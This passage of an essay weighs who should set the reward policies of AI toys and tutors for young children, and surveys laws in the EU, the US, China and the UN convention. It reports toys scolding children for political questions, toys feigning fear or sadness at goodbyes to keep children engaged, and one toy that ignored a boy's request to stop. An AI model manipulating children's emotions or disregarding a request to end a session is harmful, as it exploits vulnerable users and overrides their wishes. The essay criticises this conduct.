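Clayton therefore disagrees with Brighouse and Swift mostly about what parents do with their children at the dinner table. They nearly agree about the toy bear, because a machine that rewards devotion while the parents are elsewhere does little for family closeness.

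This doesn't mean the law should stop parents from setting a toy bear to reward saying grace. Officials would have to inspect families' private settings to enforce such a ban. European human-rights law also requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. But a company can decline to offer the setting.

A more serious objection to parents' authority is that some would use it badly, like the father who wants a bear to become unfriendly when his son cries. Many others wouldn't use it at all. If a company sells a million bears and nine in ten parents never open the settings, whoever chose the default settings has set the reward policy for 900,000 children.

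### Makers, and the toy that answered questions about Taiwan

The argument for letting a company set the reward defaults rests on its technical knowledge. It can test a 15-second pause with hundreds of families and correct a fault overnight, and a court can make it pay for harm. This is a good reason to let companies decide how to carry out a policy, but not to let them choose the values behind it, as some already do in effect.

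Raicu, in *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, describes NBC News tests of a plush toy that ranked high among the cheaper results in Amazon searches for children's AI toys. When testers asked whether Taiwan is a country, the toy repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". The toy was a Miiloo. Spichak quotes a toy of the same brand calling a question about Xi Jinping and Winnie the Pooh "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful".

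The statement about Taiwan is content, meaning something the toy tells a child, while the reprimand is a consequence of something the child did. If she asks fewer questions about politicians afterwards, the toy has punished her curiosity. A parent who checked only the toy's facts could miss this.

It is unclear who chose these responses. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to undermine national unity, so Chinese developers have strong reasons to train their models accordingly. The rules don't cover services that a company offers only abroad, but a plush toy sold abroad with one of these models inside still has a model trained this way. The Chinese government can therefore influence what an American child hears from a toy, even if the toy company never considered how it should answer questions about Taiwan.

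A toy with an American model would have different assumptions, and one that changed the subject would also teach a child something about which questions are welcome. Every toy that talks freely involves some such choices, but a company can disclose the ones it knows about and stop its toy from scolding children for asking.

A language model's developer has some authority over the toy maker too. After PIRG published its tests of Kumma, OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, from using its models, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising under-18s applies to every developer that uses its models. Loona, a robot pet, also uses OpenAI's technology, and the company partnered with Mattel in 2025.

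A developer can thus discipline a toy company much faster than a court can. But OpenAI's rule concerns danger and exploitation, and a toy could obey it while giving a girl the most attention when she complains about her brother. In December 2025 OpenAI published principles for how its models should treat users aged 13 to 17, including encouraging them to seek support from people offline. Those principles come closer to a reward policy, but they don't cover younger children. Raicu quotes a PIRG finding that the companies behind adult chatbots don't currently recommend them for children.

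Apart from makers' interest in keeping children playing, the main argument against leaving the reward policy entirely to them is that one mistake can affect many children. Children Now (2026), a Californian advocacy group, warns that a single flaw could reach millions of children at once, and that updates can change a toy after a family has bought it. A toy that parents approved in December may therefore behave differently by March.

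### What schools and governments can add

A teacher watches children from many homes deal with one another, so a school is a natural place to teach the standards they all need. Unlike a toy company, a public school also answers to elected officials. The school's authority is weaker where families' beliefs differ. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that public schools may not force pupils to salute the flag, and in 1962 that they may not sponsor official prayers.

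A public school that lent out bears that rewarded children for saying grace would therefore clearly be in legal trouble. A bear that praised children for reciting the Pledge of Allegiance might survive a challenge if pupils were free to decline, though a five-year-old who gets a story for joining in is unlikely to think of declining. Both rulings restrain only public bodies, so a private company may sell either bear.

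Schools are also tempted to value a quiet room. A teacher with 30 pupils may come to like an AI tutor that rewards children for sitting still and not arguing. Such a tutor would make pupils more compliant, and families couldn't easily return it because the school chose it.

Governments base their claim on what families can't do for themselves. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 laws on children and technology in September 2026 and argued that parents "can't compete with the engineering" (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). This is a good argument for state control over the methods AI toys and tutors use to influence children. Parents can't tell whether a software update taught an AI teddy bear to sound sadder at goodbyes, but a regulator can demand the company's records. A regulator can also protect children whose parents would choose cruel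 settings.

It is a much weaker argument for state control over values. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that some toys are "planting ideas". Removing some of those ideas may well be right, but a government that can decide what toys praise could also have them praise loyalty to the government. Not hitting is the only one of the three targets that a government can safely require or promote. It can allow families their own practices on the other two without having a machine reward either.

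### The child's say

The bear's policy is about the girl's conduct, and only she knows some things, such as whether a silence felt fair or like losing a friend. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views a right to express them in all matters that affect them. Adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity.

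A five-year-old can't weigh the evidence on rewards, and she would probably choose a policy that gave her many stories. Relying on what she says she wants is also a problem, because the toy can change what she wants. A toy bear that looks frightened when she leaves may make her want to stay. The company could then cite her wish to stay as proof that she likes the policy.

That is a reason to distrust surveys of how much children love their toys. But she should still have some powers that don't depend on her liking the bear. She should be able to end a session with one ordinary sentence. One boy's toy kept suggesting activities after he told it to go to bed. She should also be able to say "that wasn't fair" and have the bear send a parent the complaint and a record of what happened. By eight or nine she could help choose the rules, as children help write classroom rules.

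### What the law reaches in December 2026

Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws to address other problems, such as sexual content and the misuse of personal data, but some of these laws still limit what a toy may reward.

| Law or text | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | In force | Reward policies likely to cause significant harm |
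| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Testing and records, for some school tutors and possibly some toys |
| EU toy safety regulation | Applies from August 2030 | Product safety, including mental health |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties start in July 2027 | Some praise, pressure to stay, and claims to have feelings |
| California SB 867 | Starts in January 2027, ends in 2031 | Access |
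| New York's toy ban | Starts in February 2027, lasts five years | Access |
| New York's chatbot law | Signed in October 2026 | Content and emotional dependency |
| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | In force | Data |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Content, dependence and obstacles to leaving |
| UN Convention on the Rights of the Child | In force, but not in the US | Governments' duties |

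#### The European Union

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines would apply this ban to an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the examples include addictive "reinforcement schedules", so the guidelines cover how a toy rewards a child as well as what it tells her. The ban protects everyone under 18, according to 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children*.

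A company can be liable even if it meant well. The European Commission explains that a neighbouring ban on manipulation can apply even when a system learns manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The Commission also accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, and that harm that would be minor for an adult may be significant for a child. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

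But because the fines are heavy, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. The bans plainly don't cover the bear that praises sharing. They might cover a toy that looks frightened at every goodbye, but somebody would have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, and researchers have hardly begun the studies that could show it. Arthur Cox's list of systems unlikely to cause significant harm includes companions designed to increase engagement without manipulation or deception. Learning apps and toys that generally benefit children also stay legal unless they meet all the conditions of the ban.

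In education, the Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom robot therefore cannot legally reward pupils for looking cheerful, though a toy that does this at home is not automatically illegal.

The Act also imposes duties such as risk management and record-keeping on systems it classes as high-risk. These include tutors that schools use to evaluate learning and steer what a pupil does next. A toy is likely to count as high-risk only if it needs an outside body's assessment before sale, which many toys don't. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

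The EU's new toy safety regulation will make manufacturers consider risks to children's mental health as well as dangers such as choking and toxic chemicals. It applies only from August 2030, when a girl who is five now will be eight or nine. An assessor could use it to question why a toy bear goes silent for five minutes at a time, but the regulation sets no standard for what a toy should praise.

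#### The United States

California has the law that comes closest to regulating a reward policy. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with the user. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop such a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

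- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support

A bear that said it was sad to see a girl go would probably break two of these rules, but one that told her "that was kind" after she shared would break none. The statute doesn't specify which acts deserve praise, so a company could reward saying grace or singing patriotic songs as long as the praise was moderate. The list also doesn't cover silence. A bear that ignored a child until she apologised could comply with every item, though the company would still have to assess whether this might cause severe emotional harm.

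The law also divides authority between the state and parents. By default, a chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send notifications, and a child may use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must publish a child safety policy, and CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) describes independent audits and a right for harmed children to sue. But the audit reports that companies send to the attorney general are confidential, so parents can't use them to learn what a toy rewards.

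SB 1119 deletes the special duties towards known minors in California's earlier chatbot law, including the duty to tell them that they are talking to an AI. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, but most of the new duties in SB 1119 start on July 1, 2027, so children there may have less protection for six months.

A companion statute, SB 867, bans making or selling toys with companion chatbots in California until January 1, 2031, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). It defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. The ban doesn't cover an app on a tablet, a smart speaker that doesn't form a relationship with its user, or a robot like Shelly that responds to blows without conversing. Families can also keep the talking bears they already own, and SB 1119 would presumably govern the chatbots inside.

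New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys takes effect 90 days after Governor Hochul signed it in November 2026, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports from the governor's announcement. A separate law from October bars companies from offering under-18s chatbots that pretend to be human or build emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The dependency rule could apply to a policy that rewards a child for confiding in a toy instead of in her mother.

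At the federal level, COPPA requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. It limits what a company may do with the girl's words but does not regulate the bear's reply. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in October 2025, would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* also mentions a federal bill on AI toys and a Maryland bill that failed.

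#### China and the United Nations

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. Under the draft, companies may not design a service to replace users' social lives or make users dependent on it, and may not obstruct a user who wants to leave. A child needs a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion, and the guardian can see a summary of use and set limits. These rules would apply to the scared face Miko 3 makes when a child says goodbye. The draft also requires content to fit official values, so it would give the state power over the values a service promotes as well as the methods it uses.

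The UN convention gives families a larger role. Article 5 requires governments to respect the guidance parents give a child on exercising her rights, in keeping with her developing abilities. Article 14 applies the same idea to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The freedom belongs to the child, and her parents' authority to direct how she uses it should shrink as she grows. The articles don't settle the argument with Clayton, since he and a religious parent could each cite part of Article 14 in support. They also don't bind toy companies directly, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

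In 2021 the committee that monitors the convention went further. Its guidance on digital technology, General Comment No. 25, asked governments to make sure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. Taken literally, this would rule out a toy bear that praises sharing, and even an app that reminds children to brush their teeth. The committee was probably thinking of hidden or commercial influence, but its wording shows how hard it is to ban harmful influence without banning all influence.

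### Three ways to divide the decisions

None of these laws says who should choose what a machine rewards. The arguments for the different claimants suggest three workable arrangements.

| Decision | Public list, family switch | Rules written by the family | No moral rewards for young children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours to reward | Makers, from a public list | Parents | Nobody |
| Barred means | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
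| Length of silences | Regulator, using trials | Parents, up to a legal limit | None allowed |
| Disclosure | Every rule and every change | How the toy carries out the parents' rules | What the toy was designed not to reward |
| Off switch | Parent or child | Parent or child | Parent or child |

Under a public list, companies could reward only the few standards that everyone has reason to accept, such as taking turns and not hitting. A regulator would bar toys from feigning pain, staying cold until a child apologizes, or objecting when a child says goodbye. Parents could turn off the reward for any standard, and the packaging would list all the standards. Emily Goodacre, who co-wrote the Cambridge report, told Spichak that AI toys should carry labels like those on food, with details of the training data, safeguards and underlying model. It would be useful for the label to include what the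 toy rewards, too. The company would have to announce any update that changed the list.

This arrangement lets each party decide roughly the matters it is competent to judge. The drawback is that someone must maintain the list, and pressure groups will want to add to it. A language model also has tendencies that nobody wrote down, so a regulator would have to test how each toy responds as well as check the list. Families who want a machine to reward children for saying grace would have to do without one, but that loss seems small because they can still say grace with their children.

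If families set the reward policy, the toy bear would arrive with no moral rewards switched on. The company would supply the reward mechanism, and the regulator would ban the same methods. Parents could then teach what matters to them, and toys would be less likely to push large numbers of children toward the same values. The harm would fall mainly on children whose parents choose badly. A limit on the bear's use of silence would restrict how a father could discourage his son from crying, but he could still have the bear praise the boy for never crying. Busy parents might also set no rules, leaving the model's own tendencies to determine what the bear rewards.

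The most cautious policy would keep machines out of moral training until children are older. Common Sense Media (2026) recommends no AI toys for children of five and under, and caution up to 12. A government could ban the toys, as California and New York have done temporarily, or allow them to play and tell stories but not to reward or punish conduct. The milder rule would be hard to enforce, because a toy that responds more warmly to some remarks than to others is rewarding those remarks.

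A ban is easier to enforce, but it would take away a possible source of steadiness from a child in a harsh home. It also only delays the choice. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that lawmakers will face the same problem when the ban expires. The foundation was also concerned that an earlier version, which covered products for under-18s, would ban tutoring tools. California later lowered the age to 16 and limited the ban to physical products, which partly addresses that concern.

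The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to find out what the toys do. New York State Senate's *S. 9408* (2026), as first printed, orders a study within four years and lists 14 topics, including emotional attachment, parental controls and ways of making money. The list does not include what behaviour the toys reward, although officials may add other factors. California's statute bans making the toys as well as selling them, and its text has no exception for research. A university laboratory there might be breaking the law if it built a talking bear to test whether praise makes children more generous.
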